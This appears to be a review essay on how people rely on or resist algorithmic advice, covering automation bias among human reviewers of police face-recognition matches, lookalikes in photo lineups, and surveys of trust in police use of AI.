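In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to act as admissions officers at a business school. Participants saw eight facts about each of several real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. During a warm-up of 15 students, some participants saw how their own predictions turned out, some saw how the model's did, and some saw both. A control group skipped the warm-up. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

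People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than human forecasters. This result held in all four studies that varied what participants had seen. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in a task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, but as a group they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

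In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model make forecasts. Seeing human forecasts go wrong had little effect on confidence in humans. Inflated expectations of machines don't fully explain this asymmetry. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were about 6 and 2, so in proportion they overestimated themselves at least as much as they overestimated the model. Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may be why the "learning" label in *Preventing algorithm aversion* made people more willing to use an algorithm.

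The aversion was limited. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had watched it make predictions still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

### Giving a machine more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often favour machine advice. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the truth. Half the participants read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it came from the algorithm, and 30% when it came from people. The gap was similar when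 participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

People can favour an algorithm and still use it too little. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the combined guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. Logg and colleagues estimated that the most accurate weights would have been about 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person.

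### Why the results differ

Whether participants had seen the machine make mistakes explains most of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on accuracy, and they point out that Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to a human or were indifferent. Detectives are in a similar position because they often get no such feedback.

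People's willingness to follow an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let people choose which answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. A judge reading a warrant application might therefore trust the software more than a detective who has compared the two photographs herself, because the judge may have no opinion of his own about the faces.

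Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. Experienced investigators might likewise resist face search software, but if so, they might resist a colleague's opinion just as much.

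The kind of task also matters. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues told 143 German students that an algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and human experts 60%. The students imagined running a business and chose whether the algorithm or an expert would do a job for their customers, earning €4 if the job succeeded. For serious jobs (driving, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files), 51% chose the algorithm. For dating, recipes and weather forecasts, 71% did.

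Only 10 of the 22 students with the criminal files chose the algorithm, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion about criminal justice in particular. Choosing the experts cost a student just 40 cents on average, and some may have gladly paid that to express the view that a person should handle a matter affecting someone's freedom, rather than because they doubted the algorithm's accuracy.

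### Public decisions and selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert in public decisions. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people).

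The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call following advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". The effect was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm, with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have answered carefully because they knew they were being studied, and the experiment can't separate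 the two explanations.

Selective adherence would be easy to miss in police work. Suppose officers accept 30% of the candidates that a face search returns. That average could combine a rate of 40% for candidates who look like the officers' idea of an offender with 20% for the rest. Arrests would then be unequal even if the software were equally accurate for both groups. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often officers accept matches of equal quality from each group.

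Albright studied real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. Albright used this difference to estimate the recommendation's effect, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 50%. If judges would have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases without a lenient recommendation, they would be lenient in 45 with one.

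This is a large effect for a recommendation that judges were free to reject, so deference is probably not just a quirk of online experiments. But the study compared a machine's recommendation with no recommendation, so a human adviser might have swayed the judges just as much. The result also doesn't establish automation bias, because the additional lenient decisions may have been good ones.

### Cadets and aircraft

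*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had no practice and at most ten seconds to answer. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

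Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

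The public may have deferred more because they were less skilled, not because they were more gullible. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The gap in deference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

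Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting right advice, was about equally common in both groups, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. The cadets' figure of 44.4% is probably misleading. About half of their 516 trials, or 258, should have had right advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of them as aversion. Cadets who could identify 77% of aircraft in practice can't have started with the wrong answer nearly 90% of the time. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who kept a right answer that matched the AI's advice, which is not aversion.

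The cadets switched answers about as often with the AI (6.5% of trials) as with the human analyst (6.1%), a difference that chance could easily produce. What they read about the adviser's preparation had a much larger effect. They switched in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they read that this was still under way. This information barely affected how often the public switched. As in the name experiments, claims about how good a system is seem to affect reliance more than what kind of thing it is.

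Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and its cadets were more often male and knew more about AI than the public sample. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered in 2025. To measure the effect of training alone, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a group of cadets or police recruits.

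### What agreement can show

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, measured automation bias by counting how often people agreed with an AI. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to invented candidates whose profiles were based on real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The AI was simulated, and its recommendations were right half the time. Participants agreed with 58.9% of them without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

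Agreement with a machine isn't enough to show bias, because agreeing with correct advice is not a mistake. People can also agree with a machine by coincidence. If an officer and a program each judge 90% of face pairs correctly and make their errors independently, both will be right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% of pairs even if the officer never looks at the program's answer.

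The parole study's agreement rate is more informative than most because its AI was right exactly half the time. A person who ignored such an AI would agree with it half the time on average, however good their own judgement, so agreement of 58.9% suggests that the AI influenced people. Daish and colleagues also report how accurate the decisions were, so readers can calculate how often people agreed with right recommendations and how often with wrong ones.

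| Condition | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if people ignored the AI | 60% | 40% |
| AI recommendation | 68% | 49% |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 66% | 47% |

The first row is based on the participants' 60% accuracy when they decided alone. A wrong recommendation seems to have raised their error rate from about 40% to 49%, and a right one lowered it by a similar amount, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The nine-point rise in errors is a better measure of harmful deference than the 58.9% agreement rate.

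Even this rise may not be automation bias in the strict sense, which means following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. The study counts a decision to deny parole as an error if the person in the original record did not reoffend. Participants could not know this outcome, and a short list of past offences may not have suggested it. In the easier aircraft rounds, by contrast, participants could check the advice against the picture in front of them.

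The study's main claim, that AI help and the chart made decisions fairer, is also doubtful. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone who was 60% accurate for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points from chance alone. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers of cases, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement.

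### Conditions on the job

Police officers work under pressures that these experiments mostly leave out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which reviews earlier research on automation bias, reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. An officer who gets a plate alert while driving may have seconds to decide whether to stop a car, while a detective with a candidate list often has days to look for other evidence. The aircraft task is more like responding to the plate alert, although its participants did not risk stopping an innocent driver.

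*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reports that social accountability (having to answer to others for a decision) has reduced automation bias. Its effect in a police force probably depends on which decisions officers must explain. An officer who expects a defence lawyer to ask what else supported an arrest has a reason to check the match. If supervisors ask only why officers ignored an alert, accountability could increase deference.

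Training could help if it gives officers practice with both right and wrong outputs. A course that shows only the machine's failures might teach them to reject everything, and the national security professionals forecast poorly when they ignored good advice.

Officers may also handle hundreds of alerts from the same system, while the cadets saw ten aircraft. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 99 of 100 plate alerts are right, an officer can go weeks without seeing a reason to double-check, and is then poorly prepared for the one that is wrong. With gunshot alerts, though, an officer who arrives and finds nothing often can't tell whether the alert was set off by a firework or by a shooter who has left.

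## Experiments on people who check face matches

An officer who reviews a face match can compare the two photographs directly, and an experimenter who knows whether they show the same person can count the officer's mistakes. This makes these experiments closer to police work than the ones about share prices or students' grades. They can also separate wrong matches accepted because the faces are hard to tell apart from those accepted because the system's result swayed the reviewer.

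### Why a search nearly always finds somebody

A template is the string of numbers that describes a face, and a gallery is the database of known faces. According to NIST, the US standards agency, most programs score the probe (the image to be identified) against every face in the gallery and sort the scores. The settings then determine which candidates the reviewer sees. A slide by Grother lists eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Staff would review all eight under one policy, but only the one scoring above a threshold of 3.0 under another.

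When the right person is not in the gallery, a face search still ranks whoever looks most like them first, unless it requires a minimum similarity score that no one reaches, which leaves the list empty.

Even a strict threshold lets some wrong candidates through when the gallery is large. Suppose 1 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produces a false match. Searching a million faces, none of them the right person, should then yield about 10 false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. At a rate of 1 in a million, the expected number falls to one, but the chance of at least one false match is still 63%.

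This arithmetic assumes good images and a random gallery. Blurred or low-resolution probe images can produce more false matches. A random gallery also includes many easy comparisons, such as a young man with an elderly woman, which keep the average false match rate low. If the probe image shows a young man and the gallery is mostly booking photos of young men, the search will probably return more than ten false matches.

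Larger galleries also contain closer lookalikes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched booking photos of Black men for eight people whose own pictures had been excluded. On a scale where 1 means identical templates, the top candidate's similarity to the person sought averaged 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 with 5,000 images and 0.41 with 24,000.

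### Two measures of a reviewer

Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers tell faces apart from how readily they say "same". A hit means saying "same" when the photographs show one person, and a false alarm means saying it when they show two. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The two measures are:

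sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion: c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

A person who cannot tell the faces apart has a d′ of 0, and better reviewers have higher values. The criterion is positive for someone who leans towards "different" and negative for someone who leans towards "same". Here is an invented example of one reviewer working with and without a verdict on the screen:

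| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Screen displays "match" | 88% | 32% | 1.64 | −0.35 |

With the verdict, the reviewer answers "same" more often but is no better at telling faces apart. Out of 100 wrong candidates, the reviewer accepts 32 instead of 20. This affects the choice of remedy, because practice at comparing faces might raise d′ (the ability to tell faces apart), while hiding the verdict would remove its effect on c (the threshold for answering "same").

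### The same verdict from a computer or a person

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether people's face-matching decisions depend on whether they think a verdict came from a computer or a human. They gave volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". One of these groups read that the labels came from a computer, and the other read that they came from a human. Within each group, half the people saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so the labels gave no useful information. The analysis covered 343 people.

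| Label on the pair | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the criterion, but the differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found that wrong labels made people less accurate, and proposed that labels draw attention away from the faces. That distraction should lower d′, so the Maryland results count against their explanation.

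The label had a modest effect on any one judgement. Ratings on a seven-point scale differed by an average of 0.39 of a step between the two labels. The abstract reports a difference of a "full step", but this holds only at the two middle cut-offs in the analysis.

Attributing the labels to a computer or a human made no detectable difference to their effect. The false alarm rate was 8.7 percentage points higher with "same person" than with "different people" when the labels were attributed to a computer, and 8.3 points higher when they were attributed to a human. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. The reported test statistics imply a margin of error of about nine points on the comparison between the two sources, so one could still be much more persuasive than the other.

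This experiment compared sources, and the machine was called a "computer" throughout, so it cannot show the effect of the word "AI". It does show that a verdict can sway a reviewer who has no special faith in machines. A later paper from the same research group, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), found that an algorithm's verdict had more influence when masks covered part of the faces.

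### Trusting a system that is usually right

Real systems are usually right, so ignoring them also causes errors, whereas volunteers in the Maryland study would have lost nothing by ignoring the labels. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people to judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the answer of a simulated face recognition system. They told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the system, but participants would have scored 95% by accepting every answer. Carragher and Hancock (2022) had found the same pattern in five earlier experiments, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. People overruled correct answers and failed to catch wrong ones.

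Before using the system, 130 of the 160 participants said they trusted it to help them. Their accuracy improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who did not trust it. But when the system was wrong, the trusting participants gave the right answer only 53% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. Without the system's answer, both groups got about 78% of these pairs right. The analysis of responses to the system's errors was exploratory and covered only two errors per person, so the difference between the groups needs replication.

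If this result holds up, an agency that encourages its reviewers to trust the software could raise their overall accuracy but make them worse at catching its mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of someone whose job is to catch errors, because a reviewer who accepted every answer from this system would score 95% and catch none. Still, 15 participants judged all 40 pairs correctly with the system's help, so some people can both accept its correct answers and catch its mistakes. An agency would have to test people to find them, because participants' confidence in their own ability had almost no relation to their accuracy.

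One possible safeguard is to make reviewers give their own answer before they see the system's. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, did this with 129 people, who saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Seeing the answer from a system that was right 92.3% of the time raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%. But on pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell at every time limit. They switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of trials where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 7% of those where they had been definite. They could not look at the faces again before switching, although a detective usually could.

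The form of the system's verdict also matters. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a real system that made no errors on their 160 pairs, only 16 of which showed different people. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by similar amounts, and nobody reached 100%. But the group that saw no scores leaned more towards "match", and its confidence shifted as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones. Among people who saw scores, confidence shifted less when a score was near the threshold. The researchers ran the groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

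Mueller and colleagues also gave the second group a questionnaire about trust in AI in general. The answers had almost no relation to how much a person's accuracy improved with the system. Carragher and colleagues asked about trust in the system on the screen and found a relation. A group of 56 is too small to rule out a modest link, but the difference between these results is a reason not to predict how officers will use a face search from their opinions about "AI".

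### False matches from commercial software

Most of these experiments used pairs from standard face tests, or verdicts the researchers invented. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, instead collected false matches from four commercial programs of similar accuracy. The programs made nearly nine million comparisons among good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people. For each program, the researchers found the thresholds that gave false-match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They sorted pairs of different people into the three bands between those thresholds and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, with one substitution to avoid repeating a face.

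The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one program on a tablet, with no time limit. Nine of the pairs were false matches and three showed the same person. In the table, "I am not sure" counts as a rejection, and the middle percentage is calculated from the reported d′ and c.

| False-match rate of the band | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
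| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers caught most of the false matches in every band, but the share they caught fell from 91.5% in the loosest band to 79% in the strictest, so the share they missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half". The decline makes sense because photographs of two different people need a high similarity score to pass a strict threshold, and such photographs often look alike to a person too. Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. They may have leaned towards "different" because three-quarters of their pairs showed different people.

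Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings unintentionally make the remaining false matches harder for reviewers to catch. That isn't a reason to loosen the settings, because stricter ones still leave far fewer errors after review. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these miss rates would accept nearly 90 of them. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 produces about ten, and reviewers would accept about two.

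The results also varied by program. In the strictest band, the reported d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the programs, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when choosing software. But each percentage rests on three pairs of faces, even though about 200 people reviewed each program's pairs. One pair of near-doubles could make a program look bad, so a buyer would want the test repeated with many more faces.

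The reviewers never saw a program's score or decision, so the study measures how difficult the errors are to spot, not deference. In practice, a reviewer may both struggle to spot errors and defer to the program. In the Maryland experiment, the label "same person" made people more willing to call two faces a match, lowering their criterion by 0.11 compared with no label. The same shift here would raise the share of false matches accepted in the strictest band from 21% to just under 25%. This study used only good images, so poor ones from security cameras could add more errors.

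### A lookalike in a photo lineup

After a face search, police may ask a witness to confirm the result. In a photo lineup, the suspect's picture appears among several "fillers", pictures of people the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses will usually pick a filler, which reveals the guess. This safeguard fails if the suspect is innocent but looks more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a face search selects people for their resemblance to the culprit.

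Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. The students first learned a "culprit's" face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of similar men. After a short break, they looked at six pictures one at a time and decided whether each showed the culprit. Some lineups included him, while others kept the same five fillers but replaced him with the top candidate from a search of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images.

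| Sixth picture in the lineup | Picked that picture | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the largest gallery, students picked the innocent lookalike more than twice as often as with the smaller ones. They picked each filler only about 8% of the time on average, so guessing alone doesn't explain the increase. The abstract also reports that larger galleries made students more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence with the largest gallery was 6.2 out of 10, which was significantly higher than with 5,000 images (5.4) but not with 500 (5.8). These averages also include students who picked a filler.

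The experiment had only eight culprits, and the lineups from the largest gallery covered just six of them, so one or two very close lookalikes could account for much of the jump. Police galleries are far larger. Argueta and colleagues mention a Michigan search of about 49 million photographs and expect the problem to be worse at that scale, but the experiment did not test this.

The software chooses a man because he resembles the person on camera, and the witness may choose him for the same reason. If he is innocent, one coincidence of appearance has produced both pieces of evidence, though a detective may think they are independent. The students' choices give a rough idea of how much this weakens the witness's evidence. They picked the culprit 55% of the time and the lookalike from the smallest gallery 8% of the time, so they were nearly seven times as likely to pick a guilty man as an innocent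 one. When the lookalike came from the largest gallery, they were less than three times as likely to do so.

When a witness picks the suspect from a lineup after a face search, the choice can add some evidence, but much less than it seems to, because both the search and the choice depend on the suspect's appearance. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a phone record placing the suspect elsewhere, does not have this problem. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup after a face search unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime.

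### What it means for a human to review every match

Argueta and colleagues describe a standard police workflow in which a trained examiner looks through the top candidates and selects one. In this workflow, a promise that a human reviews every match could be true but give little information about how many errors the reviewer catches. The reviewer has to choose among several similar faces or reject them all, which is harder than judging a single pair.

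Experience alone does not seem to make people good at checking face matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found that passport officers who checked about 60 candidate lists a day were no more accurate than untrained students, and that people made errors on about half the lists. The software was from an earlier generation, but newer software may not make the task easier. Argueta and colleagues cite a study by Clothier and colleagues in which more accurate programs produced lists that were harder to judge, because the wrong candidates looked more like the probe image. Specialists did better in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, where students scored 46% on a candidate-list test, forensic examiners scored 69%, and seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76%.

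Other information on the screen can influence which face people choose. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a probe image and three candidates, none of whom was the person in it. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar, but were no more likely to identify him as the culprit. In this task, 74% picked somebody, although they could have correctly answered "none of them". In a second task, participants most often misidentified the candidate whose randomly assigned biography suggested guilt, for example by mentioning a past conviction for similar crimes.

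Adding a second reviewer may not help much if that person sees the first one's decision, since labels from a human swayed people in the Maryland study about as much as labels from a computer. Reviewers could instead rate the faces without seeing the software's score or a colleague's answer, and the agency could combine the ratings afterwards. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking the power of partnership* by averaging each of 73 people's ratings with a program's. The average was better than either alone when the person and the program were close in accuracy, even if the person was somewhat worse. When the person was much worse, the average was usually less accurate than the program alone.

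An agency that relies on human review therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are. It could mix known false matches into their work, with the same match threshold and image quality as in real cases, and count how many they reject. The public could then learn what share of false matches the reviewers catch.

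## Surveys on trust in police that use AI

Most people never see a face match or meet the officer who reviewed it, and they may know only that their police force uses "AI" or "facial recognition". Survey experiments test whether such phrases change how much people trust the police. Researchers ask randomly chosen groups the same question with one phrase changed, so any difference between the groups' average answers comes from the phrase or from chance.

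### One phrase added to a question

Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. They collected 18,758 answers between July 2020 and April 2021. Some people read a question about "American police precincts", while others read about precincts "that use" a particular tool or kind of training.

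| Phrase added to "police precincts" | People | Average trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 4.53 | – |
| Mindfulness training | 668 | 4.50 | −0.03 |
| Smartphone apps | 640 | 4.32 | −0.21 |
| Implicit bias training | 672 | 4.02 | −0.51 |
| Machine learning algorithms | 645 | 3.98 | −0.55 |
| Artificial intelligence systems | 730 | 3.73 | −0.80 |

Mentioning AI lowered trust by 0.80 points, from above the midpoint of the scale to below it. Mentioning machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, lowered trust by 0.55, so only the remaining 0.25 can be due to saying "AI" instead of "machine learning". Collins and Jones do not test that difference, and it may be due to chance. The 0.21 drop for smartphone apps was not statistically significant, and the groups were of similar size, so a gap of 0.25 is close to the borderline of significance. For companies, trust was also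 lower with "AI" than with "machine learning", but by only 0.13.

The question did not describe any system, so even a reliable gap of 0.25 would reflect people's guesses about what the police had bought as well as the name. One person may have read "AI" and imagined a robot on patrol, while another read "machine learning" and imagined a program that sorts crime reports. Readers of a newspaper headline have to make the same guesses, so the result may be a fair guide to how people react to headlines.

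Much of the drop in trust may have little to do with machines. Implicit bias training, which teaches officers about prejudices they may not notice in themselves, lowered trust almost as much as machine learning did. People may take any mention of such training as a sign that the police have a problem, or they may object to it politically. Less fashionable technology can also lower trust. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Merola and others in which mentioning licence plate readers lowered trust in the police among people who mostly trusted them.

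The paper's table marks the 0.03 drop for mindfulness training as highly significant (p < 0.001). This is almost certainly a mistake, because a drop seven times as large was not significant and, according to the text, mindfulness training made no reliable difference for the police.

The effect of AI also depended on the institution. Trust in hospitals started at 4.38, nearly as high as trust in the police, but fell by only 0.36, so the police's higher starting point doesn't fully explain their larger loss. Trust in government agencies rose slightly, from 3.05 to 3.24. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI, so mentioning AI would raise their answers. Police precincts are part of government too, so a poll about "government use of AI" could easily give the wrong impression of how people feel about police use.

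The survey began about five weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and ended well before ChatGPT existed. This timing doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but the drop could be larger or smaller today.

### A named tool and a general one

People may be more comfortable with a specific tool than with "AI" in general. *Facial Recognition & Sponsorship*, a 2025 conference abstract by Gunderson, reports a survey experiment that varied the type of AI the police would use and whether a local police chief or a private organisation backed it. Facial recognition received more support than general AI tools, particularly among white and Republican respondents. Who backed the tool made little difference.

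The result surprised Gunderson, since facial recognition is one of the most controversial police technologies. A possible explanation is that people can imagine what facial recognition is for, such as finding a robber from a photograph, whereas "AI tools" could mean anything, including software that predicts who will commit a crime. If so, a police force could get more support for a tool by naming it than by advertising it as AI.

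The abstract gives no sample size, question wording or effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or what the "general" tools were said to do. The survey also doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because facial recognition is only one of the things that "AI tools" might include. To do that, researchers would have to ask half of a sample about "facial recognition" and the other half about "AI facial recognition", and give both halves the same description of the software.

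### Who uses the tool, and on whom

Schiff and colleagues used the term "AI" in every version of their question and varied the circumstances. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans read that either their local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI-based tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for signs of misconduct by officers. Half the respondents also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. All of them read that critics warned of errors and threats to privacy.

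People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Support for the plan averaged slightly below the midpoint for both agencies, and the 0.07-point difference between them could be chance. About 42% of people asked about the FBI strongly opposed paying more tax or sharing personal data for the tool, compared with 35% of those asked about the sheriff.

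Schiff and colleagues attribute the sheriff's advantage to closeness to the community, but politics probably explains part of it. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Schiff and colleagues note that most US sheriffs are Republicans. A police chief in a large city might not have the same advantage.

On average, people supported the tool that predicted crime and the tool that investigated officers about equally. Strong Democrats slightly preferred the one that investigated officers (3.08 against 2.99), while strong Republicans slightly preferred the one that predicted crime (2.70 against 2.58). Strong Democrats supported both tools more than strong Republicans did, although Democrats in the survey felt less warmly towards the police. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some people may prefer the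 risk of a biased algorithm to that of a biased officer. Black respondents were relatively less supportive of predicting crime, but the difference was barely statistically significant and did not appear in trust or in willingness to pay taxes or share data.

Telling people that the agency lacked the expertise to use the tool fully did not detectably change any of their answers. The public can therefore support a system that an agency is not competent to run, so whether staff can use the software has to be checked separately.

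### The same mistakes from a model and a person

An experiment at the University of Toronto conflicts with the idea that people might prefer a biased algorithm to a biased human. For *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (2023), Mok, Nanda and Anderson showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Half the participants read that the predictions came from a "credit analyst", and half that they came from a "statistical model". After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

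The assessor wrongly predicted that four of the ten applicants would not repay their loans. For some participants, these mistakes were about two men and two women. For the others, all four were about women. The assessor also correctly predicted that the fifth woman would not repay, so in this second version it predicted that none of the women would.

Participants rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst, and were about half a standard deviation less willing to have their own bank use it. They also said they understood the model's predictions less well than the analyst's, although neither assessor explained anything. Ratings of the two were similar until the first mistake, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err.

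When all the mistakes affected women, ratings of the model dropped significantly further than ratings of the analyst. When the mistakes affected both sexes evenly, the model's ratings also dropped further, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants rated the analyst who rejected every woman about as favourably as the model whose mistakes affected both sexes evenly. In written comments, two people praised that analyst as fair.

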